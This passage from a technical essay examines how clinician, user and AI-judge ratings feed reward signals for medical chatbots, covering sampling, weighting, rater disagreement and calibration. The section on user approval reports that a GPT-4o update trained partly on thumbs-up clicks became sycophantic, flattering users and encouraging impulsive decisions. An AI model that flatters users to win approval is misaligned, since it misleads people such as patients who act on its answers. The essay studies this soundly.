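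Winslow and colleagues divided the work according to five principles: safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalization. The generalists rated everything except safety. Fifteen physicians and scientists rated safety and checked whether statements agreed with medical consensus. For safety, they had to assume that the user believed the answer and acted on it, then rate the severity and likelihood of the resulting harm. Asking about harm directly is sensible because *Preferred, Not Safer* found that clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to safety.

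AI raters covered all five principles, including harm, so that the team could check the system often. The researchers recommend relying on AI raters for well-defined criteria and keeping people for subjective or high-risk ones. This division is reasonable, but it rests mainly on judgement about expertise. The generalists did not rate safety, so we can't tell from the study how many dangers they would have missed. Google used the ratings to evaluate and improve a product and did not test them as a training reward.

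Real users noticed different problems. About 13,300 people tried the first version over five months. In surveys, diaries and interviews, they complained that answers were generic or repetitive and ignored earlier conversations. A rater who sees one answer at a time would have trouble noticing that. The team added a memory of past conversations to the next version.

### When users' approval misled training

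Users' reactions are the cheapest human feedback to collect at scale, but they can mislead, as OpenAI found in 2025. On April 25 the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

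A new reward can do this without anyone touching the old one. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' clicks give them 0.4 and 0.9. The total depends on how much weight the clicks get:

| Weight on clicks | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.66 |

These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not publish its weights. It also changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and called its explanation an early assessment. It is unknown how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks.

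The checks before release failed partly because they relied on the same kind of signal. OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users, and their clicks, preferences between answers and usage suggested they liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI released the update because of the users' apparent approval. It later called this the wrong decision.

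A thumbs-up or thumbs-down click records whether the user liked an answer at that moment. A patient may well like hearing that chest pain is nothing to worry about, even if that is wrong. This bias is systematic, so collecting more clicks would not remove it. Clicks could still help locate problems, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

### Random samples and harder cases

Once a team has chosen its questions and raters, it has to decide which answers the raters will see. A random sample is the safest choice because it represents all the cases, including those where nobody expects a problem.

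Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculated how many human ratings a study needs if an AI judge rates every case and people rate a random subset. The number depends on $R^2$, the share of the variation in human ratings that the AI ratings can predict. With an $R^2$ of 0.7 and 2,000 AI ratings, a study needs 65 human ratings to match the precision of 200 human ratings alone. More AI ratings cannot reduce that below 60, which is 200 × (1 − 0.7). The median correlation of 0.69 in Li, Li and colleagues' review corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.48, at which the same study would need about 110 human ratings.

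People can also rate more of the cases where the judge is less reliable. In one of Kim's examples, the judge has an $R^2$ of 0.8 on 500 cases and 0.3 on another 500. The best design uses 94 human ratings, 33 for the first group and 61 for the second. By the same formula, sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101. Kim found savings of up to 12.9% when the judge's reliability differed greatly between groups (0.8 against 0.1) and barely 2% when it differed moderately (0.6 against 0.3).

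Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, included the price of each rating. For a team that wants to estimate the average human rating, the best share of cases to send to people at random is

$$p = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{AI}}}{c_{\text{human}}} \cdot \frac{E}{V - E}}$$

where the $c$ terms are the costs per rating, $E$ is the average squared difference between AI and human ratings, and $V$ is the variance of the human ratings. In the Rwanda study, a clinician's rating cost about 76 times as much as the most expensive AI judge's. At that ratio, people should rate about 11% of cases if $E$ is half of $V$, and about 6% if it is a fifth. If $E$ is about as large as $V$, the AI ratings do not help and people should rate every case.

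When some cases are harder for the AI judge than others, the best probability of choosing a case for human rating is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that case, and people should rate all of the worst cases. But a team needs human ratings to learn where the judge goes wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this a cold-start problem and add that AI judges' estimates of their own uncertainty are imperfect.

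A judge's uncertainty can be useless for finding systematic bias. A team that sent clinicians only the verdicts the judges were unsure about would probably never have found the Rwandan judges' failure on demographic bias. Looking for disagreement between judges would not have revealed it either, because they all made the same error.

Other models can still help find errors that they don't share. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, simulated users with different preferences and had a small model predict which answer each would choose. They used three other models to help estimate where those predictions were wrong, and replaced 20% of the predictions with true labels. A policy trained on the resulting labels achieved 75–86% of the improvement from using only true labels. When they instead replaced the predictions about which the small model was least certain,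 the policy achieved 40–49%. The full improvement was probably only a point or two on the study's 100-point accuracy measure, and all the training labels came from existing datasets.

Ding and colleagues also asked whose preferences should get the human labels. Their method estimates the value of each label roughly as

$$\text{value} \propto \text{expected error removed} \times \text{group's weight} \times (\text{current accuracy} + \varepsilon)^{\rho - 1}$$

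where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, and setting $\rho$ below 1 favours people whom the AI labels represent badly. When the team doubled the weight of a random tenth of users, that group received over a third of the budget. Its labels became 9–10 points more accurate, but average accuracy fell, as did accuracy for the worst-served users. A health team would face the same choice if its judge were worse in Kinyarwanda than in English. In this experiment, though, the choice made little difference after training. Across four settings, the trained policies' results differed by at most 0.13 points on each measure.

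### Learned routing

Routing means deciding automatically which cases go to people and which stay with the AI judge. Miranda and colleagues' *Hybrid Preferences* (2025) presented an early method that learns how to divide preference comparisons between human and AI labellers. *Trace-Aware Routing for Cost-Effective Human–AI Collaborative Labeling* extends the idea to judges of AI-generated images and sends people the cases an AI has probably labelled wrongly.

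The most striking savings come from Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, a method for finding wrong AI labels with a reward model. It has four steps:

1. An AI judge labels every pair of answers, and the team trains a reward model on those labels.
2. The reward model scores the same pairs. The team ranks them by how far the answer that the judge preferred outscores the other one. A small or negative gap means that the label does not fit the pattern in the rest.
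3. The team reverses the labels at the very bottom of the ranking without asking anyone. People label the pairs just above them.
4. The team trains a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels with the largest gaps. It then returns to step 2.

On a dataset of chatbot dialogues, this raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the pairs. On Reddit summaries, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Compared with labelling randomly chosen pairs, the gain per human label was 16 times as large on the dialogues and five times as large on the summaries. Policies trained on the resulting labels did slightly better than policies trained on human labels alone. On the dialogues, they won 58.1% of comparisons with the starting model, against 55.7%.

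Those comparisons used an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A bigger concern is that Xu and colleagues changed the human labels before the experiment. They trained a reward model on all the original labels, reversed those that conflicted with its predictions (25% for dialogues and 20% for summaries), and treated the result as the truth. RLTHF therefore used a reward model to look for errors relative to labels that another reward model had already made more consistent. Clinicians' labels would not be so consistent, and the savings might be much smaller.

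Six per cent of the dialogue dataset's 161,000 training pairs is also a large number, about 9,700 human labels. At the Rwanda study's price for a clinician's rating, these would cost nearly $90,000, even if comparing two answers cost no more than rating one. The lesson for smaller budgets is that a few good labels can have little effect among thousands of unreliable ones. When the researchers stopped repeating the human labels and removing doubtful AI ones, accuracy on the dialogues reached only 75.8% after five rounds, compared with 87.7% with both steps.

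RLTHF also depends on the AI judge being right most of the time. If the judge is biased toward long answers, the reward model will learn that longer is better. Pairs in which the judge wrongly chose the longer answer will then look reliable, while those in which it rightly chose the shorter one can fall to the bottom of the ranking, where the team reverses the label. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the most reliable-looking labels, amounting to less than 0.1% of the data. This should expose a judge that has misunderstood the task, but it could miss a subtler bias.

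### Reweighting a sample chosen for difficulty

A team that sends mostly hard cases to clinicians finds more of the judge's errors, but it also gets a distorted picture of how common they are. Recall the judge that picked the shorter answer in 45% of pairs when clinicians would pick it in 60%, a bias of 15 points. Suppose there are 10,000 pairs, and the bias is 5 points on 8,000 routine ones and 55 points on 2,000 hard ones. The team has 300 ratings and uses 240 of them on hard pairs:

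| | Routine pairs | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Bias | 5 points | 55 points | 15 points |
| Pairs rated | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Pairs each rating stands for | 133 | 8.3 | – |
| Simple average of the ratings | – | – | 45 points |
| Weighted average | – | – | 15 points |

The simple average makes the bias look three times as large as it is. If the team added 45 points to the judge's 45%, it would conclude that clinicians prefer the shorter answer 90% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2 in favour of the shorter answer, when the gap should be 0.4. A policy trained on the larger gap would learn to leave out useful advice.

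Weighting each rating by the number of pairs it represents gives the right answer. In general, the team divides each observed difference by the chance that the case had of being selected:

$$\hat{b} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{rated}} \frac{H_i - G_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of pairs and $\pi_i$ is the chance of selecting pair $i$. $H_i$ is 1 if the clinician prefers the shorter answer and 0 otherwise, and $G_i$ is the same for the judge. A routine pair had a 60 in 8,000 chance of being selected, so its difference counts 133 times.

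Weighting removes the distortion, but the estimate is still less precise. Suppose the judge and the clinicians disagree on 15% of routine pairs and 65% of hard ones. The weighted estimate then has a margin of error of about 8 points, compared with about 5 for 300 pairs drawn at random. The square-root rule would make a hard pair only about twice as likely to be selected as a routine one, since √(0.65 / 0.15) is 2.1. About 200 of the 300 ratings would then go to routine pairs, and the margin would be slightly smaller than for the random sample. A team mainly trying to measure average bias should therefore favour hard cases only mildly. *Metric Match* (2026) instead uses several AI models' labels to choose cases that should give an accurate estimate of how well a judge agrees with people.

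Weighting can't make up for cases that had no chance of selection, and Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) show in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* that leaving out any such cases biases the estimate. If a team always picks the 300 pairs on which the judge is least certain, it learns nothing about the judge's confident errors. A simple remedy is to pick a case at random some of the time. The team also has to record each case's chance of selection. When cases are picked one after another, these chances change as the pool shrinks, so Farquhar and colleagues derive weights that adjust for this.

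Weighting is less clearly useful when the human labels are used for training. Farquhar and colleagues found that it could be ineffective or harmful for neural networks, because concentrating on informative cases sometimes helped the network generalize. RLTHF increases that concentration by giving its hand-picked labels extra weight. This can work for replacing wrong labels, but the same labels would give a misleading estimate of the judge's average error unless the team weighted them to correct for how they were picked.

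This correction cannot fix thumbs-up data, because users choose which answers to rate. Nobody knows the probability $\pi_i$ that a relieved patient, or one who came to harm, would click, so the team cannot divide by it.

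## When clinicians disagree with each other

A team that measures an AI judge's error against one clinician's rating assumes the clinician is right, but a second clinician would often rate the same answer differently. If the differences are random, averaging several ratings removes most of them. If clinicians hold different views of good care, extra ratings only measure the disagreement more precisely, and someone has to decide which view the reward should follow.

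### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, looked for this problem in mental health. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, on subjects from ADHD to suicidal thoughts, and collected replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going through the rating scales and practising on examples. They then rated all 360 replies on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written them.

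The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers themselves:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The term $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ is variation that arises because some raters are stricter than others, and $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ is everything else, including disputes over particular answers. Identical ratings would give an ICC of 1. By the convention that Jafari and colleagues follow, anything below 0.40 is poor, and every factor fell below it:

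| Factor | ICC | Alpha | Rater A's mean | Rater B's mean | Rater C's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
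| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The psychiatrists disagreed most on some of the most dangerous subjects. For replies about suicidal thoughts, their ratings were on average 0.60 points from the reply's mean, compared with 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. The figure for hallucinations was also 0.60, although the paper's abstract puts suicide and self-harm first. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be chance, but it is small. Ratings of 4, 4 and 5 would give 0.44, and ratings of 3, 4 and 5 would give 0.67, so the psychiatrists typically differed by a point or two. The ICCs are probably so low partly because there was little real difference between the replies.

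The interviews suggested that the psychiatrists had different clinical outlooks. Rater A first checked whether a reply could hurt someone and was satisfied with most that could not. Rater B cared most about empathy and practical steps, because a cold reply might make the user close the chat and never try again. Rater C stressed cultural context and gave high marks for boundaries only when the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, so C scored 332 of the 360 replies 2 on boundaries. Rater A required only that a reply suggest professional help and not pose as therapy. Of the 170 replies that A scored 4 on boundaries, C scored 163 as 2.

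Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled and that better calibration would not remove it. Their case is convincing for boundaries, since C could state the rule and had applied it almost without exception, but it is weaker elsewhere. They say C found the replies both more harmful and less adequate than the other raters did, and they take this as a sign of a coherent outlook. But a 5 for severity in their rubric means "no foreseeable harm", so C's high severity scores mean that C considered the replies safer than the other two raters did.

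The study cannot show how common each outlook is, because its only raters were three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States. Each rated every reply once, so we don't know how often they would have changed their own ratings. They also saw single replies with no history or follow-up, and had to imagine the person receiving them. "I might imagine a different person than you do," Rater B said. The researchers call the study an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels.

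### Strictness is not the same as ranking

The alpha of −0.203 on boundaries looks like the most damning figure, since it means agreement worse than chance. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement on the same answer, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the ratings among the answers, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Suppose one rater scores three answers 3, 4 and 5, and a stricter rater scores them 1, 2 and 3. The raters are two points apart on every answer, so the average squared difference is 4. Two ratings drawn at random from all six also have an average squared difference of 4, so alpha is 0, meaning agreement is no better than chance, even though both raters rank the answers in the same order. With a larger gap in strictness, alpha would be negative.

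A constant difference in strictness between raters doesn't affect GRPO as long as the same person rates every answer in a group. If Rater A rates one answer and Rater C rates another, C's answer starts about 1.7 points behind on boundaries, regardless of its quality. A team can avoid this by assigning each group of answers to one rater, or by first subtracting each rater's average from their scores. Neither step makes it possible to rank answers by C's boundary scores, because 92% of them are identical.

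The ICC that Jafari and colleagues report also counts differences in how strictly the psychiatrists scored as disagreement. It may therefore understate how often they would have preferred the same reply in a pair, and matching those preferences matters most for a reward.

### What physicians disagreed about in HealthBench

HealthBench allows a much larger test with narrower questions. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the 60,896 yes-or-no labels that physicians gave when OpenAI checked its grader. Physicians split on 22.5% of cases, a case being one answer judged on one criterion. The researchers divided the variation in the labels into three parts:

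| Source | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Which physician gave the label | 2.4% |
| Which criterion it was | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

Strictness therefore hardly mattered, in contrast to the psychiatrists' ratings, probably because yes-or-no questions leave less room for it.

The 81.8% that Borgohain and Mariathas treat as noise in physicians' judgement must also include differences in whether answers meet a criterion, because their model has no term for the answer under review. Physicians said "met" 77% of the time, so two physicians labelling at random at that rate would disagree on 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). They actually disagreed on about 22%, or 62% of the chance level. By this rough calculation, disagreement between physicians accounts for about 60 of the 81.8 points, and differences between answers that both physicians saw account for the other 22 or so.

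That still leaves agreement corrected for chance at only about 0.38, not far above the 0.32 among clinicians in the Rwanda study.

Most attempts to explain the splits failed. Medical specialty made little difference, and a model using surface features such as length and wording barely separated disputed cases from undisputed ones (AUC 0.58). Missing information was the clearest explanation. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the user's message was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. A team could give its raters the missing facts, but this would help only modestly, because the type of uncertainty explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement. It could also hide whether a response asks for missing facts, which a good answer may need to do because real patients leave them out.

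The data cannot show how divided the profession is on any one case, because 94.1% of cases have exactly two raters. If physicians are evenly split on a case, two of them will still agree half the time. If nine in ten would say "met", two will disagree 18% of the time. A disagreement between two raters may therefore mean that the profession is divided or only that one rater holds an unusual view. Adding a third rater does not settle the question, because *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) notes that, with hate-speech labels, one person misreading the post can produce a 2–1 split.

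No physician labelled the same case twice either, so a lasting difference of opinion looks the same as a slip. Slips may be common. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-reading a biopsy with atypia, a borderline finding, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Those prompts were not clinical, but a clinical team could easily check its own raters' consistency by showing each of them a few answers twice.

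### Better instructions and agreed rubrics

Clinicians can agree well even about suicide when the questions are concrete. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested VERA-MH, a rubric for how chatbots respond to people at risk. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Their form had 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts when it should have. Their alpha was 0.77. They had trained beforehand, received feedback after every 30 conversations and saw whole conversations instead of single replies. The study doesn't show which of these helped most. A later paper, *VERA-MH* (2026), attributes better agreement between clinicians and AI judges to narrower questions asked in a fixed order.

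All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind the rubric, so they may have shared an approach to rating. Even so, they were not unanimous on a quarter of the ratings. When two of them differed, the most common disagreement (27.5%) was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", the opposite ends of the scale.

The rubric also decides in advance a question that divided the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study. Under VERA-MH, a chatbot that fails to remind users that it is an AI gets "Suboptimal" for boundaries. A clinician who shares Rater A's outlook can apply that rule faithfully while thinking it wrong. High agreement then shows that clinicians understood the rule, and the people who write the rubric have to settle whether the rule is a good one. This is often an improvement, because people can challenge a written rule in a way they can't challenge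 an average.

Clinicians can disagree when applying a rubric even after experts have agreed on its content. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, October 2026) presents a general tool for grading health AI. A panel of 23 experts revised it over three rounds until nobody had a substantive objection. Fifteen clinicians then used its ten four-point scales to rate 250 outputs, including answers to patients, medical images and letters between doctors. Depending on the task, two clinicians chose exactly the same rating 31–53% of the time. Merging "agree" with "strongly agree", and "disagree" with "strongly disagree", raised this to 59–80%. Many differences were therefore matters of degree, so a team using such scales for a reward might do better with the merged categories.

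The OMNI panel resembled a Delphi process, in which experts give their views separately, see a summary of the group's views and revise their own over several rounds. Researchers have also used Delphi panels to write safety taxonomies for psychiatric intake. The method suits setting criteria, which a panel does once, but it would be far too slow for rating thousands of answers.

In adjudication, raters discuss each disputed answer and settle on one label. Jafari and colleagues argue against relying on it because long discussion may produce conformity, and because on a question like boundaries one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible position. Their objection is weaker when a rater has overlooked a sentence or got a dose wrong, since discussion can then establish who was right. But the Rwandan doctors still agreed poorly after their discussions. If a team also kept the ratings from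 before the discussion, it could see which disputes came from mistakes.

### What an average of 1, 5 and 5 means

Suppose a user hints at suicidal thoughts and a chatbot replies warmly but gives no crisis line. Two psychiatrists rate the reply 5 because it keeps the person talking. The third rates it 1 because the omission could be fatal. The average is 3.7, a mildly favourable verdict that none of them holds. A duller reply to the same user gets 4, 4 and 3, which also averages 3.7. Which reply training favours depends on the rule for combining the ratings:

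| Rule | Warm reply (1, 5, 5) | Dull reply (4, 4, 3) | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.7 | 3.7 | Neither |
| Median | 5 | 4 | The warm reply |
| Share rating it 4 or more | 67% | 67% | Neither |
| Lowest rating | 1 | 3 | The dull reply |

Averaging has a good defence. A policy has to give each user some answer, and GRPO needs one number for each answer it scores, so a team that preserves disagreement still has to combine the ratings in the end. An equal average is easy to explain and gives no rater a veto. For pairwise choices it even has a plain meaning, since a figure of 60% is the share of clinicians who prefer that answer. Averaging also cancels random error. If one rater's reliability is $\text{ICC}$, the reliability of the average of $k$ raters is

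$$R_k = \frac{k \cdot \text{ICC}}{1 + (k-1)\,\text{ICC}}$$

Pooled over all eight factors, the psychiatrists' ICC was 0.27 for a single rater, which gives 0.53 for the average of three raters and 0.77 for the average of nine. Ratings of boundaries would need 32 raters to reach 0.75. At the Rwanda study's price of $9.17 per clinician per answer, nine raters would cost about $83 for each answer and 32 would cost about $293. With panels this large, a second panel from the same profession would roughly reproduce the first panel's average, but that would not show that the average describes good care.

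The best argument for preserving disagreement is that an average discards information the team may need. If one of three psychiatrists gives a response a 1 for potential harm, that is a warning, and an average reward of 3.7 hides it. Individual ratings let a team apply one rule to tone and another to danger, and change either rule later without paying for new ratings. Jafari and colleagues add that averaging is a policy choice, because it determines which mistakes the system makes and which patients suffer from them.

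How to handle disagreement between clinicians depends on what their ratings are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) names extension, evidence and authority as separate roles for annotators' judgements. If the ratings are evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, averaging or adjudicating them makes sense. If clinicians are deciding what a chatbot ought to do, combining their ratings is closer to holding a vote, and the team should report who was given a vote.

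Using the lowest of the psychiatrists' ratings for boundaries would give at least 92% of the replies a 2 or less, leaving the model almost nothing to learn from. A sensible compromise is to average the ratings for factors with decent reliability and to review any reply that gets a low rating for serious harm.

### Modelling raters and predicting the spread

A model of each rater separates a clinician's habits from the quality of the answer. Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, did this for psychiatric triage and documentation. They wrote 57 questions with several plausible answers, had eight experts rate every option from 0 to 100, and deliberately kept the questions on which the experts disagreed. Their model gives the probability that rater $a$ prefers option $i$ to option $j$ as

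$$P(i \succ j \mid a) = \sigma\big(\gamma_a + \alpha_a(\beta_i - \beta_j)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is an option's quality, $\gamma_a$ is the rater's offset and $\alpha_a$ is how sharply the rater separates good options from bad. With no offset and a quality gap of 1, a rater with $\alpha_a = 2$ picks the better option 88% of the time and one with $\alpha_a = 0.5$ picks it 62% of the time. But all raters share a single set of $\beta$ values, so if half the experts firmly prefer one option and half the other, the model will score the two nearly equally, much as an average would. Lamparth and colleagues built the dataset for evaluation and did not train a policy on it.

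Other methods predict how widely people would differ on an answer. A reward model could then return an average and a spread, and a team could subtract part of the spread from the reward. The warm reply's ratings of 1, 5 and 5 have a standard deviation of 1.9, against 0.5 for the dull reply's 4, 4 and 3. Subtracting half the standard deviation from each average would give the warm reply 2.7 and the dull one 3.4.

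Predictions of disagreement are not yet accurate enough to rely on heavily. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), the predicted spread of ratings correlated with the actual spread at only about 0.3–0.45, and the models underestimated disagreement on the most disputed items. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that predicted ratings more often form separate peaks on answers where people disagree more, which is the right pattern when raters give scores of 1, 5 and 5. Neither result comes from clinicians' ratings, and the poor predictions for HealthBench suggest that clinical disagreements may be harder to predict.

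Pairwise choices alone are not enough to measure how much raters disagree. If 60% of raters prefer one answer, raters who mostly agree may consider it slightly better, or a divided group may consider it much better on average. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) therefore adds coarse labels such as good, normal and bad to fix the scale. A clinical team that wants to estimate disagreement should collect some ratings of single answers as well as choices between pairs.

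### What has been tested in training

Pooling is by far the most tested approach, because ordinary RLHF fits one reward model to everyone's judgements. Researchers have also trained models with some of the alternatives, mostly general chatbots. *RE-PO* (2025) learned a reliability score for each of 227 annotators during preference training, gave the less reliable ones less weight and obtained better policies. This is attractive if the outliers are careless, but the method identifies unreliable raters by how poorly their labels fit the model, so it could also discount a clinician like Rater C, whose ratings were unusual but consistent. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) directly compared ways of handling disagreement, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites it as evidence that the choice of method can change how the trained model behaves.

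The closest test in medicine left disputed answers out of training. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a small model with GRPO on medical rubrics, using two AI judges. When the judges' scores for an answer differed by more than 30% of the scale, the team replaced its reward with the average of the undisputed answers in its group. Its advantage was then zero, so training neither encouraged nor discouraged it. The results on HealthBench were:

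| Source of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 33.8% |
| Average of the two | 30.7% |
| Average, without the most disputed answers | 34.7% |

Dropping about 5% of the answers turned a harmful average into a slightly useful one. A version that used a different pair of judges and gave more weight to the more confident one reached 36.4%, but one of those judges also graded the test. The disagreement in all these runs was between AI models, and it is unknown whether dropping answers that divide clinicians would help in the same way.

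So far, researchers have used agreement among experts mainly to check clinical rewards. For example, in *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on material from psychiatry articles and then compared it with the consensus of three clinicians. When the model and the consensus each favored one of two answers, they matched in all 152 pairs for clarity but only 72% of 205 pairs for clinical accuracy and completeness.

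Leaving out disputed answers is a particular problem in mental health. If psychiatrists disagree most about suicide and psychosis, those answers will drop out first, and the policy will learn least about the conversations where mistakes matter most. Jafari and colleagues suggest using disagreement to trigger human review or more cautious behaviour after deployment. Human review requires someone who can respond in time, and caution is also risky because a user in crisis may experience a refusal as rejection. For these cases, a team will usually do better to have clinicians write down what the chatbot must do, and record who disagreed, than to leave the cases out of training.

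## Adjusting an AI judge's scores with human labels

The simplest way to use human ratings is to correct the AI judge's scores without changing the judge itself. A team collects answers that both the judge and clinicians have rated, fits a formula that predicts the clinicians' ratings from the judge's output, and applies it to the judge's output for each new answer. This works even when the judge is a commercial model whose weights the team cannot change.

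Researchers have tested nearly all of these corrections as ways to measure quality, but have rarely tested them as training rewards. This matters because a correction can make a judge's scores much more accurate without changing what the policy learns.

### Correcting the score alone

The simplest corrections turn the judge's score into another number and use no other information about the answer. Temperature scaling fits a single quantity, the temperature $T$:

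$$p' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{logit}(p)}{T}\right), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to answers that clinicians accept 70% of the time. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 2.6 turns 0.9 into 0.70 and 0.8 into 0.63. It leaves 0.5 unchanged, so it cannot fix a judge that is too lenient across the whole scale. Platt scaling can, because it fits a shift $b$ as well as a slope $a$, giving $p' = \sigma(a \cdot \mathrm{logit}(p) + b)$. Beta calibration fits three parameters and can adjust high and low scores differently. Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing step function closest to the human ratings, without assuming a formula for the curve.

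Quantile matching lines up the two sets of scores by rank. If 30% of the judge's scores are 4 or lower, and 30% of clinicians' ratings are 3 or lower, then a 4 from the judge becomes a 3. In symbols, with $F_J$ and $F_H$ as the shares of judge and human scores at or below a given value,

$$g(j) = F_H^{-1}\big(F_J(j)\big)$$

*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared quantile matching with more than a dozen other methods on five non-medical datasets of ratings from 1 to 5. Quantile matching cut the median error by 31%, to 0.53 points, and needed few labels. Across the methods that learn from one label or one batch at a time, stopping after 200 labels typically left the error 5–6% above its minimum, and stopping after 100 left it about 9% above.

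Correction brought the judges' scores closer to the human ratings, but the corrected scores were no better at showing which answers people preferred. The median rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction. Most of the methods adjust scores with a function that never decreases, so they cannot reverse the order of two scores.

Quantile matching can fail to correct a judge even when it ranks every answer in reverse order. In the earlier example, the judge scored four answers 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, while clinicians scored them 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Both sets contain the same numbers, so quantile matching leaves the judge's scores unchanged.

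Correction can also help a team replace an expensive judge with a cheap one. Averaged over all the methods, it closed 84% of the gap in error between GPT-OSS-20b, a small open model, and GPT-5. A team that only needs average scores could reasonably switch to the small model, but a reward would still rely on that model's ranking, which correction doesn't change.

No method worked well on one of the five datasets, BiGGen Bench, where every task has its own rubric. Subasic and colleagues conclude that how uniform the task is matters more than which method is used. HealthBench may have the same problem, because most of its criteria apply to only one conversation and a single correction would have to cover thousands of criteria.

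### Why rescaling cannot change which answer wins

GRPO measures each reward against its group's mean and spread, so a linear correction has no effect on the policy. Suppose a team replaces every reward $r$ with $r' = ar + b$, where $a$ is positive. The mean $\bar r$ becomes $a\bar r + b$ and the standard deviation $s$ becomes $as$, so the new advantage is

$$A_i' = \frac{(a r_i + b) - (a\bar r + b)}{a s} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s} = A_i$$

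The slope and intercept of a fitted straight line cancel when the advantages are computed. A curved map, such as Platt scaling, changes the sizes of the advantages, but the answer with the highest score keeps the highest advantage. Isotonic regression can also merge neighbouring scores into a tie, but it never reverses their order.

To reverse a wrong preference, the correction has to use something about the answer besides its score. Suppose a judge overrates long answers, and the human ratings suggest taking off 0.1 for every 100 words above 300 and adding 0.1 for every 100 words below. The table compares this with a simple rescaling, $r' = 0.5r + 0.2$:

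| Words | Judge's score | Advantage | Rescaled score | Advantage | Length-adjusted score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.90 | +1.26 | 0.65 | +1.26 | 0.60 | −0.90 |
| 500 | 0.80 | +0.63 | 0.60 | +0.63 | 0.60 | −0.90 |
| 200 | 0.60 | −0.63 | 0.50 | −0.63 | 0.70 | +1.51 |
| 150 | 0.50 | −1.26 | 0.45 | −1.26 | 0.65 | +0.30 |

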